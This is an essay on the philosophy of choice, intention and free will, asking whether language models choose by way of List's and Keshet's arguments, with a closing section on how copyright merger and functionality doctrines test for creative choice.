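If both cans are worth 5, the result is 5 whatever $p$ is, so she loses nothing by tossing a coin and doesn't have to search for a nonexistent reason to prefer one can. If A is worth 5 and B only 3, a fair coin gives an expected value of 4, while taking A gives 5. Icard explains in *Why Be Random?* that, on this standard picture, random decisions are rational only when the options are equally attractive. He argues that randomising can also help agents with limited memory. Game theorists recommend it against an opponent who would exploit a pattern, as when a footballer takes penalties. The footballer then has a reason to randomise but may have no reason to shoot left on a particular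 occasion.

Tossing a coin can't remove all picking, though. Someone has to assign heads to one of the cans, and if she tosses another coin to decide which one, she has to assign that coin's sides too.

Reasons can also fail to decide between options that aren't tied. A woman may find that neither law nor music would be the better career for her. A slightly higher salary in law would break a tie, but it may not settle her decision. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) calls such cases hard cases. Holton, in *The Act of Choice*, argues that choice is needed precisely when people can't judge what is best. Their beliefs and desires don't determine what they choose, but they aren't picking at random either, because they often draw on abilities that help them choose well. A chess master, for example, may settle on a strong move before she can say why it is strong. If Holton is right,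 Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition is too narrow, because someone can choose an option without first preferring it.

### Does choice need the ability to do otherwise?

Aristotle held that anyone who has the power to do something also has the power to refrain from it. Many philosophers have worried that if earlier events determine everything people do, nobody could ever have acted differently, and so nobody acts freely. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out this argument and notes that compatibilists, who think freedom is possible in a deterministic world, usually deny either that determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise or that freedom requires that ability.

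In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked a closely related principle, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In his counterexample, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will intervene, for example by manipulating Jones's brain. Black can tell in advance because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

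Frankfurt concludes that although Jones had no alternative, he is as responsible as he would have been without Black, who played no part in what happened. He proposes a different principle, that people aren't responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they couldn't have done otherwise.

Vihvelin, a compatibilist, thinks the argument fails. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, she distinguishes two ways Black might intervene. He might wait until Jones begins to choose the wrong thing and then stop him. Jones would then be like the man in John Locke's example who happily stays in a room he doesn't know is locked. The man can't leave, but he can decide to leave and try the door. Alternatively, Black might act on an earlier sign, such as the twitch, before Jones begins to choose. Vihvelin argues that if Black sees no such sign and doesn't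 intervene, he takes no ability away from Jones.

Vihvelin supports this with a story about a coin. Every morning Black predicts how a coin will land that evening. If he foresees tails, he rigs the toss, and if he foresees heads, he leaves it alone. The coin always lands heads, but on the days when Black does nothing, it has an even chance of landing tails. So although it will never land tails, it doesn't follow that it can't on those days. Frankfurt's defenders could reply that what the coin can do depends on the whole situation, including Black. Vihvelin considers only the coin and its immediate surroundings, which seems the better way to work out what a particular thing is able to do.

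Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's example is also incompatible with Frankfurt's own account of action. On that account, the coasting driver counts as guiding his car because he could brake. A hidden device that would stop him from braking therefore seems to weaken his guidance, even if it never switches on.

Frankfurt's example is about responsibility, but it also bears on choice, since Jones appears to make up his mind in the ordinary way. Fischer (1982) observes in *Responsibility and Control* that the agent in such cases believes several actions are open to him when only one is. The options an agent represents can therefore differ from those available to him. If Jones does choose, then a choice may require only that the agent represent several options, even if just one is available.

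### What is intended and what is only foreseen

A woman with a toothache chooses to have the tooth pulled instead of filled. Until the extraction on Thursday, she intends to have it pulled, and this intention leads her to book an appointment and take the afternoon off. She intends the extraction to relieve her pain. She foresees that it will also make her jaw sore, but doesn't intend that. If her jaw isn't sore afterwards, she won't do anything to make it sore, but if the toothache continues, she will go back to the dentist.

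People intend their means as well as their ends. Grisez holds in *Christian Moral Principles* that someone who takes a painful treatment for the sake of health chooses the treatment just as much as the health. Regret doesn't change what a person chooses, so a man who kills a disabled child to spare it a miserable life still chooses to kill, even if he is sorry to do it.

Bratman discusses two bombers who both expect to kill children. One bombs a school so that the deaths will terrify the enemy into surrender. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. The first bomber has to work out how to make sure that the children die. He must reject any other operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate them, and if they move, he has to change his target. The second bomber may be just as much to blame, but the deaths play no part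 in his planning, and his plan would succeed even if the school were empty.

Expecting a result is thus not enough for intending it. Davidson argues that it isn't necessary either. A man pressing hard on his pen may intend to make ten legible carbon copies without believing that he will succeed. If all ten come out, he has made them intentionally. H. P. Grice, by contrast, thought that in the strict sense people intend only what they are sure they will do. In his example, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, although he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said "I hope to go" or "I intend to go if I am not in prison". Davidson finds the man's statement misleading but accurate. He adds that reasons for intending to do something differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. An approaching squall is a reason for a sailor to shorten sail, but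 it isn't in itself evidence that he will. If Davidson is right, we can't tell whether an agent intends a result just from how likely the agent is to produce it.

### What each account requires

The accounts differ partly because they are about different things. In this table, "ownership" means that the reason or control belongs to the agent and not just to something acting on or through it.

| Account | Real alternatives | Representing them | Reason favouring one | Causal guidance | Stability over time | Ownership |
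|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle on choice | Yes | Yes, in deliberation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anscombe on intentional action | No | No, only awareness of the act | No, "for no reason" is allowed | Not as a prior cause | No | Yes, the agent can answer "Why?" |
| Davidson on intentional action | No | No, only a belief about the act | A reason for the act, not always over rivals | Yes, "in the right way" | No | Yes, the agent's own attitudes |
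| Frankfurt on action | Disputed | No | No | Yes, during the movement | No | Yes, the agent guides |
| Bratman on future intentions | No | Only as far as planning needs | Usually, but a plan can settle a tie | Yes | Yes | Yes, the agent's own plan |
| Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser on choosing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, preferences determine the selection | No | Yes, the agent's own preferences |
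| Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser on picking | Yes | Yes | No | Some way to break the tie | No | Not for the particular option |

Each requirement suggests something to look for in a person, an animal or a machine. Ownership is the hardest to test because people also adopt goals from others, as employees do, and can make them their own.

| Requirement | Would count for it | Would count against it |
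|---|---|---|
| Real alternatives | The system selects something else when only its reasons change | It does the same thing whatever its reasons |
| Representing them | Internal states stand for the rejected options, and altering these states changes the selection | No trace of other options, or traces that make no difference when removed |
| Reason favouring one | Reversing the merits of the options reverses the selection | The selection follows irrelevant features, such as position on a shelf |
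| Causal guidance | The system corrects its course when something pushes it off | It carries on as before and misses the goal |
| Stability over time | It keeps to a plan through distractions, rules out conflicting options and drops the plan when its point is gone | It starts afresh at each step, or persists when the plan is pointless |
| Ownership | It keeps a goal across situations without prompting and corrects impulses that conflict with it | The goal changes with whoever gives the instructions, or the control lies in a separate device |

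## Philosophical arguments over whether language models choose

The philosopher Christian List argues that AI systems can in principle make free choices. Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that systems built like today's language models can't. Neither thinks that randomness amounts to choice or that a free choice has to break the laws of nature. They disagree mainly about whether a system really has beliefs and goals if beliefs and goals best explain its behaviour.

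### List's argument

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats free will as a capacity to choose between courses of action and to control what one does. His argument has four steps:

1. A system has free will if and only if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and has causal control over its actions.
2. If the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as having all three, we have good evidence that it does.
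3. For some AI systems, this may well be the best explanation.
4. So an AI system can have free will.

An intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List counts a state as a belief if it represents how things are, and as a desire if it represents how things are to be. His method comes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as acting on beliefs and desires. Dennett held that if this works well enough, the system is by definition intentional. List thinks many people will find that definition too dependent on the interpreter. He compares a successful explanation to a driving licence, which is evidence of the ability to drive but not the ability itself.

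A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter could have picked another party and somehow compared the options. List argues that every explanation of this kind presupposes alternatives, so he rejects accounts of free will that don't require them. Dennett cited Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could "do no other" and yet seems to have acted freely. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

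Causal control means that the agent's mental states make the difference to its actions. For List this takes two things:

- Without the mental state, the agent would not have acted as it did.
- With the same mental state in similar circumstances, the agent would have acted in the same way.

When List raises his arm to vote, his intention to vote "yes" meets both conditions. The exact state of his brain fails the first, because he would have raised his arm even if a few neurons had fired differently. So he explains the action by the intention, even though the brain carries it out.

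Davidson's example of a climber tests List's two conditions. The climber's wish to be rid of his companion unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. He meets the first condition, because he would not have lost his grip without the wish. He seems to fail the second, as he should, because the same wish might have had no effect on a calmer day. But a climber who was always that nervous would meet both conditions and still not let go on purpose. List's conditions therefore rule out many accidental connections between a mental state and an action, but not all of them.

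### Open options in a deterministic system

With greedy decoding and identical arithmetic, a language model always produces the same text from the same input, so it is hard to see how it could have alternatives. Christian List replies that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it.

Suppose a customer-support chatbot handles a dispute over a refund. At the level of agency, we might say that it believes the complaint is genuine and wants to settle the dispute. Many exact internal states fit this description, because customers word their complaints differently. Suppose there are only four, $m_1$ to $m_4$. The first three lead the chatbot to look up the order, and $m_4$ leads it to pass the case to a human. If $f(m)$ is the action that follows from exact state $m$, and $S$ is the set of exact states that fit a description, then the actions possible under that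 description are

$$\text{Possible}(S) = \{f(m) : m \in S\}$$

Given $m_4$ alone, the chatbot can only pass the case on, but the description in terms of belief and desire leaves both options open. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at the low level and still have open options at the level of agency. If the best explanation of the chatbot uses the higher level, the options at that level are the ones that count.

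A sceptic will say that the second action looks possible only because we left out the details. A tossed coin also has two open outcomes if we ignore its exact speed and spin. List can accept the comparison, because open outcomes are only one of his three conditions and a coin has no beliefs or goals. He would add that leaving out detail is not always a sign of ignorance, since someone who knew the state of every neuron in a voter's brain would still need to refer to her preferences to explain why she voted as she did.

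List denies that free choices must be unpredictable, and points out that his friends can predict he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know what he likes. But either his preferences settle what he orders, so that nothing else was possible given those preferences, or they leave it open and so don't fully control it. He might reply that the options are open before the agent settles on one, and that control comes from the intention the agent then forms. To apply this reply to a language model, researchers would have to find an internal state that forms before the words and then determines them, and they can look for one.

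### When an explanation is good enough

List would attribute free will to a system only where treating it as a choosing agent is clearly the better explanation. Without this limit, his method would lead us to find choices almost everywhere. A chess program considers the legal moves and selects the one with the best score, and a thermostat could be said to "believe" that the room is too cold and "choose" to turn on the heating. List excludes both because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choice. We can describe the thermostat as a simple mechanical device, and the chess program as a system whose states are board positions, with a rule that assigns exactly one next position to each.

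The chess program is a harder case than the thermostat. Nobody could write out its move for every possible position, so a usable version of the rule has to mention how the program scores positions. List acknowledges the objection that such a rule still uses the language of choice. A strong chess program may then be a borderline case, which List can accept because he thinks judgements of free will may come in degrees.

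List also suggests that we may attribute free will to an AI system if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. This seems to make the attribution depend on how well researchers can explain the system. A model would not lose an ability because somebody found a simple account of how it picks its words. List can reply that we would only have lost some evidence for the ability. But then whether the model had the ability must depend on something other than how feasible other explanations are, and the obvious candidates are the internal representations that his definitions of belief and desire require.

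Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* gives a more exact account of what makes such an explanation good. The explanation should be accurate and easy to use, and it should make predictions in many situations that we can specify independently. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use but makes no useful predictions, because nothing except the fall indicates what the apple wants. If a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will stop after several cups and want more tomorrow. Some users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, thought it understood them, but a description of its stored responses predicted its mistakes better.

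By these standards, a language model does better than ELIZA. If a user mentions that Lu is a professor of French history, a model may go on to write that Lu teaches students and reads French. Lederman and Mahowald argue that we can easily predict this by supposing that the model believes what it was told. Predicting it from the model's weights, they argue, would be about as impractical as using neuroscience to predict whether a friend wants coffee. They accept that their argument would fail if the model contradicted itself about everything.

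An explanation can be useful even if it attributes intentions to the wrong thing. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which people watched a film of moving geometric shapes and saw a story of pursuit and fear. Treating a triangle as a bully might well help a viewer predict its next movement, but any intentions behind the movement belonged to the people who made the film. Language models raise the same worry on a larger scale, because they learned from text by people who had beliefs and goals.

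A film, however, stays the same if someone puts an obstacle in the triangle's path. If a chatbot has a goal, it should find another way when the usual one is blocked, and researchers can test whether it does. A goal-based explanation is therefore better evidence of a goal when it also predicts how the chatbot handles new obstacles than when it only explains existing text. This is still not proof, since a system might have learned separate habits for many kinds of obstacle.

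### Martela's stronger claim

List sets out criteria but doesn't claim that any current system meets them. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, claims that some do. In the abstract of his 2025 paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he discusses Voyager, an agent built on a language model that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. He argues that the only viable way to explain either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks this applies broadly to current agents that use language models.

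Martela calls this functional free will, and separates it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List would drop the distinction, since it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. The evidence is a more serious weakness, because a fictional drone can illustrate the criteria but can't show that a real system meets them. Agents of Voyager's type combine a language model with units for memory, planning and execution, so an engineer could explain at least some of their behaviour by what each unit passes to the next. Such an explanation might be less convenient than talking about goals, but Martela's claim requires it to be unworkable. If he is right about Voyager, the whole agent chooses, which leaves open whether the language model alone does.

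### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts from moral responsibility:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Systems based on transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
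5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

In philosophy, intentionality means being about something, which is different from intent. Keshet calls intentionality intrinsic if a state has meaning for the system in that state. Someone who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. This is derived intentionality, which Keshet thinks is the only kind language models have.

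He supports the fourth premise by arguing that training rewards a language model for capturing statistical patterns, not for understanding. He also cites John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols defined only by other symbols can't acquire a meaning of their own. He finds no evidence that a model commits itself to what it produces. When a model generates several lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent one, he thinks it is still selecting by statistics rather than weighing reasons.

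Keshet also answers three general defences of machine agency. He replies to supporters of the intentional stance that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it without making those beliefs mean anything to the system. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or a computer. Keshet replies that equivalent inputs and outputs don't show that a system's states have meaning for it. He largely agrees with compatibilists, since he thinks free will needs responsiveness to reasons, not indeterminism. But he says language models don't respond to reasons. For example, a model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two.

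### Where Keshet's premises are weak

Keshet writes that sampling "is not used during training". This is true of pretraining but false of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that it sampled itself. A chatbot's habits therefore depend partly on how its own outputs were rewarded, so Keshet can't infer from pretraining that they reflect only patterns in human text. This doesn't show that the model endorses its answers, though. Rewards also shape the behavior of a dog trained with treats, and few people would say that the dog has committed itself to that behavior.

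Keshet also argues that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully characterises how these models operate. Even if it does, a higher-level description may also apply. A complete description of a person's neurons would not mention promises, but the person may still have made one. Keshet can hardly object, because he allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. To conclude that this particular mechanism lacks it, he needs a reason other than the fact that we can describe the mechanism.

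Keshet's reply to functionalism does not address the functionalist position. Functionalists care about how internal states cause one another as well as about inputs and outputs, so two systems with the same outputs may differ in what they believe. To answer them, Keshet would have to examine what happens inside the network or argue that no causal organisation could be enough. He says that functional organisation is insufficient without intrinsic meaning, but this restates the point in dispute.

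*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, offers several replies to Harnad's problem. One is that a barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, so a model might represent cats without having met any. Keshet would object that the barometer represents the storm only for us. Their better reply draws on toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution kept those states because they helped toads catch flies. If a state's function determines what it represents, this history gives the toads' states their content without any interpreter. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's internal states in a similar way. Some current models also receive images, though Keshet cites evidence that they often rely on text and make little use of the images.

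Keshet's requirement that an agent regard its actions as its own is harder to answer. The intentional stance doesn't test for this, and a model could pursue a goal very flexibly without meeting the requirement. Experimenters have begun to test whether models treat outputs as their own. But the requirement is part of an account of responsibility, and choosing may require less. List thinks great apes probably have free will in his sense, although they lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. So he and Keshet could both be right that a current chatbot is not morally responsible and still disagree about whether it chose anything.

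### Who selects when the sampler draws the token

Keshet's title is right about the sampler alone, which selects tokens without using their meaning. But the network has already made some outcomes much more likely than others, and how much the result still depends on the random draw varies greatly.

Suppose a model describing a house gives "big" a probability of 0.51 and "large" 0.49. In another conversation, a user asks it for help breaking into a neighbour's email account. Suppose for simplicity that the first token determines whether the model refuses or helps, and that the probability of refusal is 0.99. These invented figures are for temperature 1, and the other rows are calculated from them.

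| Setting | "big" | "large" | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Greedy decoding | always | never | always | never |

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome still is once the network has computed its probabilities. For two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is

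$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The result is almost exactly 1 bit for the two synonyms, as for a fair coin, and about 0.08 bits for the refusal. The random draw therefore almost entirely determines which synonym appears but has very little effect on whether the model refuses.

If nothing in the network favours "big" over "large" for a reason, the selection is at most picking. Greedy decoding doesn't turn it into choosing, because it only replaces the random draw with a rule that takes the more probable word, even if the difference is trivial. A model's refusal of a request is a better candidate for a choice if nearly any other draw would also have produced it, because the explanation for the refusal then lies in the network.

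A high probability isn't enough to make an output a choice. After "San Franc", a model may give "isco" a probability of 0.99, but nobody would call the spelling a choice. It also matters why the probability is high. If the probability of refusing falls sharply when the user owns the email account, but stays high when an intruder merely phrases the request more politely, then the refusal depends on a reason against helping. If the probability depends on whether the request contains the word "breaking", the refusal is a reflex. Under the second test in List's account of control, the action should likewise follow the mental state across similar circumstances.

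Out of a thousand such requests at temperature 1, the model would help with about ten. It would be odd to say that it chose to help with those ten for some special reason, because its internal state before sampling may have been the same as in the others. These cases are more like slips of the tongue, but they are still foreseeable, and whoever sets the temperature affects how common they are. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 increases the failure rate from one in ten thousand to about nine in a hundred.

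List attributes free will to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as we say that a person chooses and not her brain. His account suggests that it may be a mistake to look for one part that does the selecting, and that the sampler could be a noisy part of the chooser. That seems fair when the rest of the system controls the important differences and the noise settles only trivial ones. When a random draw settles something important, such as whether the model helps the burglar, counting the sampler as part of the system identifies a source for the output but doesn't supply a reason for it.

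The network also has to continue from whatever token the sampler drew. A system that guides its output towards a goal should correct course after a word that leads away from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's map-reading models didn't do this when they received a random first town, and followed the wrong road to its end. A chatbot that began an answer with "Sure" but still declined to help would be a better example of guidance than one that refused from the first word.

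### Whether the goals belong to the network or the character

A refusal may fit a goal such as protecting people's privacy, but it's not obvious what has that goal. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as role-playing a character. We can then say that the character wants to help the user, and use this to predict what the chatbot will write, without saying that the network wants anything.

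When an actor plays Macbeth, the character chooses to kill Duncan, but the actor chooses only to perform the part. We don't attribute Macbeth's ambition to the actor, and his own goals needn't change if he plays a saint the next evening. Similarly, a chatbot that plays a pirate and then a nurse needn't have conflicting goals. The analogy fits Marks and colleagues' comparison of the assistant to a character in a story. It also gives List's critics an alternative explanation, because people can use a character's beliefs and desires to predict a text even though the character doesn't exist.

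The comparison with an actor is limited because an actor has a life and aims outside the theatre, and perhaps nothing similar stands behind the assistant. The assistant's actions can also have real effects, unlike a stabbing on stage. A chatbot with access to an email account really sends the message. If it keeps trying after several attempts fail, something in the system is keeping its behaviour directed at sending the message, whether we call it a goal or a role. That persistence may be what matters to the people the message affects. But for attributing intent, it still matters whether the system would drop the aim as soon as someone assigned it another character.

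A slight change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a language model does. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs, and that the model sometimes writes what it doesn't believe.

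Both replies need evidence. If any change of behaviour can count as a new agent, no inconsistency could count against the view. To avoid this, a defender has to show that behaviour stays coherent within a conversation, including when the wording changes but the task doesn't. The hypothesis that the model wants to please is easier to falsify, because it would fail if a model regularly displeased users when it could easily have pleased them, unless developers had trained it to refuse.

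### Whether models are disposed to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal representations of the world, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act on them. One objection is that a language model only produces text, so it has few ways to act. They answer that a person who did nothing but type could still want things. Some models also control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, directed a robotic arm that could find and pick up a bag of potato chips.

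Some of the evidence cited in these arguments comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. In one study, ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. The GPT-4 version didn't change its offers, but asked for less as responder if it had previously played the proposer. This suggests that the models used what had happened in one role when they played the other. It doesn't show which goal they had, because a model might offer more to be fair, to avoid rejection, or because generous offers often follow such exchanges in human texts.

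Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, often write out the plan as a list, then write code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's request and an intention to carry out the plan. Bratman, too, holds that part of the evidence for an intention is that an agent organises later steps around it.

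Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications for attributing intent to language models. The user supplies the goal, each session typically starts without any memory of earlier ones, and post-training may create a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order among them. The first seems least serious, since employees also pursue goals set by others. Lack of memory limits what an agent can intend for next month but not what it can intend during a task, and agents with a separate memory can carry plans across sessions. The patchwork is a greater problem. If an agent repairs a program because the instructions, its training and the last error message each trigger a different habit, no single aim explains the result. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

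### New names and the intention to refer

Lederman and Mahowald approach the question through meaning. They first defend bibliotechnism, their name for the view that language models are like photocopiers or libraries, which pass on what people wrote and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page flies into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because it comes from a word that somebody wrote. A model's new sentences can inherit their meaning in a similar way. The words come from human texts, and the model combines them intelligibly because it learned from intelligible combinations.

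New names are harder to explain by how people used them in the training data. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe that person, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although they assume nobody in the training data had used it for him. In another example, a model would draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which didn't exist before. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If the model had such an intention, that would explain how the new name can refer.

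They consider whether the intention could come from people instead:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training may have supplied it. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without this training could do the task nearly as well.
- The model's creators may have intended its words to refer. But one team might build a model to measure the probability of sentences and another might build the same model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
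- The user may intend the new name to stand for whoever the description fits. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance.
- The reader may supply the meaning. But if a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rainy days, people could learn the next day's weather from it, and the frog still wouldn't have used an English word.

The reply about the user is less convincing than the others. In the actual experiment, a person asked for a new name for a historical figure, and that request may be enough to fix whom the name referred to. If the prompt had come about by chance, a sceptic could deny that "Marion Starlight" referred to anyone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that answer. They conclude only that novel reference is some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, in a modest sense that doesn't require consciousness.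 The intention is also narrow, since a model might intend a name to refer to Robespierre without intending to persuade or deceive anybody.

### Communicative intentions and meaning

Some philosophers argue in the opposite direction, from the lack of communicative intentions to the lack of meaning. On an analysis inspired by P. F. Strawson, someone who asserts that it's raining intends the listener to believe it, partly because the listener recognises this very intention. An assertion therefore takes an intention about another mind. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn have argued that language models can't perform such speech acts because they can't form intentions at all. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, leaves that open and argues that they can't form intentions about mental states:

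1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. To understand beliefs and desires, one needs a causal theory of how they arise and what they lead to.
3. So language models don't understand beliefs and desires.
4. Speech acts require intentions about what others believe and recognise.
5. So language models can't perform speech acts, and nothing they produce has speaker meaning, which is what a speaker means by an utterance.

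The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In church records from Murcia in Spain, the chance of rain on a given day was 71 percent higher if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This correlation would appear if prayer caused rain, but also if droughts led people to pray and tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, $P(\text{rain} \mid \text{prayer})$ is the chance of rain when we observe people praying, and $P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{prayer}))$ is the chance when we make them pray. The first can be higher than the overall chance of rain even if the second is not. Pearl argues that a system can't infer causes from correlations unless it starts with some causal assumptions, which standard neural networks lack.

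This argument has the same gap as Keshet's account of training. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot's data include the scores its own answers received. Human texts also report experiments and state that droughts lead people to pray. Tiehen could reply that such a sentence is only another pattern of words to a system with no concept of cause. But he would need to argue for that separately, and he acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial. He also grants that language models do fairly well on tests of understanding other minds, though he attributes this to a different mechanism from the one humans use.

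Even if Tiehen is right, a model's sentences could still mean something. On Lederman and Mahowald's account of copied words, "it is raining" can keep its ordinary meaning even if nobody meant anything by producing it. Conversely, Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who has beliefs and desires but reads French aloud without understanding a word.

The lack of speech acts would not rule out choice, since a person can choose a chess move without telling anyone anything. It would matter much more for deceit. Deceiving a customer, in the ordinary sense, requires intending her to believe something false, and a system with no grasp of belief couldn't intend that, even if its messages reliably misled her.

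## How merger and functionality doctrines test for choice

Copyright covers a text only if somebody made creative choices in producing it. Judges can't look into an author's mind, so they look for those choices mostly in the text and the circumstances in which the author wrote it. They consider whether the author could have expressed the same idea differently, and whether something other than the author's judgement, such as the requirements of a machine, determined the wording. These tests don't depend on a theory of free will or belief, so they can be tried on a language model's text. American and European law also require a human author, so the tests can only show how courts would treat a model's words if a person had written them.

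### Systems, facts and the creative spark

The American rules go back to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case. Charles Selden had written a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included blank forms with ruled columns. Baker sold account books with similar forms. The Court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation but not the system. Anyone could therefore use the system, and also forms much like Selden's, because the system required them.

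Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act now excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* (2014), the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, traced two principles behind this section to *Baker*. The first is that copyright covers expression but not ideas or systems, and the second is that it doesn't cover parts of a computer program necessarily incidental to the program's function. But the court rejected the view that a text loses protection merely because it does something useful. It reasoned that all computer programs carry out some task and that Congress clearly meant copyright to cover programs.

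Copyright also requires a text to show a little creativity, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) summed up as a "creative spark". In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Court considered a telephone directory that listed people alphabetically with their towns and numbers. The company could have arranged the entries by street, but the Court still found the arrangement unoriginal, because alphabetical order was so conventional for a directory as to be "practically inevitable". An arrangement can therefore have obvious alternatives and still not count as creative.

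### Merger: when an idea leaves few ways to express it

Under the merger doctrine, courts don't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only one or a few ways. The classic case is *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), about the rules of a sweepstake that people entered with their social security numbers. Morrissey complained that Procter & Gamble had copied one of his rules almost word for word. The appeals court accepted that there was more than one way to word the rule, but found it so simple that a few people could copyright all the practical versions and stop everyone else from running such a contest. Cabay's *Going Deep* quotes the court's refusal to treat copyright as "a game of chess in which the public can be checkmated".

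The merger doctrine exists to keep ideas free for others to use, which limits what a finding of merger can show about choice. Morrissey may well have weighed three versions of his rule and settled on the clearest. If so, he chose it in the ordinary sense, and the court would still have denied him protection. American courts also disagree about what merger does. Some hold that the merged wording never had copyright, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, treats merger as a defence for the person who copied it. In the Ninth Circuit, a court that finds merger hasn't decided anything about the author's creativity.

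*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) extended this reasoning to the structure of software. Altai had rewritten a program after learning that one of its programmers had copied part of it from Computer Associates, and the court had to decide whether the new version was still too similar. It set out a method with three steps:

1. Abstraction: the court breaks the program down into its parts, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose.
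2. Filtration: it removes everything that copyright doesn't protect.
3. Comparison: it compares what remains with the program of the alleged copier.

Filtration removes the elements of a program that were dictated by efficiency, required by outside constraints such as the computer's specifications and accepted industry practices, or taken from the public domain. The court acknowledged that programmers could in theory carry out a task in many ways, but observed that efficiency may leave only one or two worth using. Two good programmers working independently could then write similar code, so the similarity would be weak evidence of copying.

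Altai's method sorts decisions differently from the philosophers' distinction between choosing and picking. A programmer who compares ten algorithms and takes the fastest is clearly choosing, because she has a reason to prefer it, but a court would filter the result out because efficiency dictated it. In a case between Atari and Nintendo, Nintendo had written a program that unlocked its console with a stream of data, using arbitrary instructions in an arbitrary order. That looks like picking, since nothing favoured one stream over another, but the court found no merger because experts showed that many other streams would have worked.

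### Whose options count, and when

The dispute between Oracle and Google concerned Java, a programming language that Sun Microsystems developed before Oracle bought the company. Java comes with a library of ready-made programs. A programmer who wants the larger of 4 and 6 writes `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)`, and a line of code, which the parties called declaring code, connects that command to the separate code that compares the numbers. When Google built its Android system for phones, it wrote its own code to carry out the tasks. But it copied about 7,000 lines of declaring code from 37 packages of the Java library so that programmers could keep using the commands they knew.

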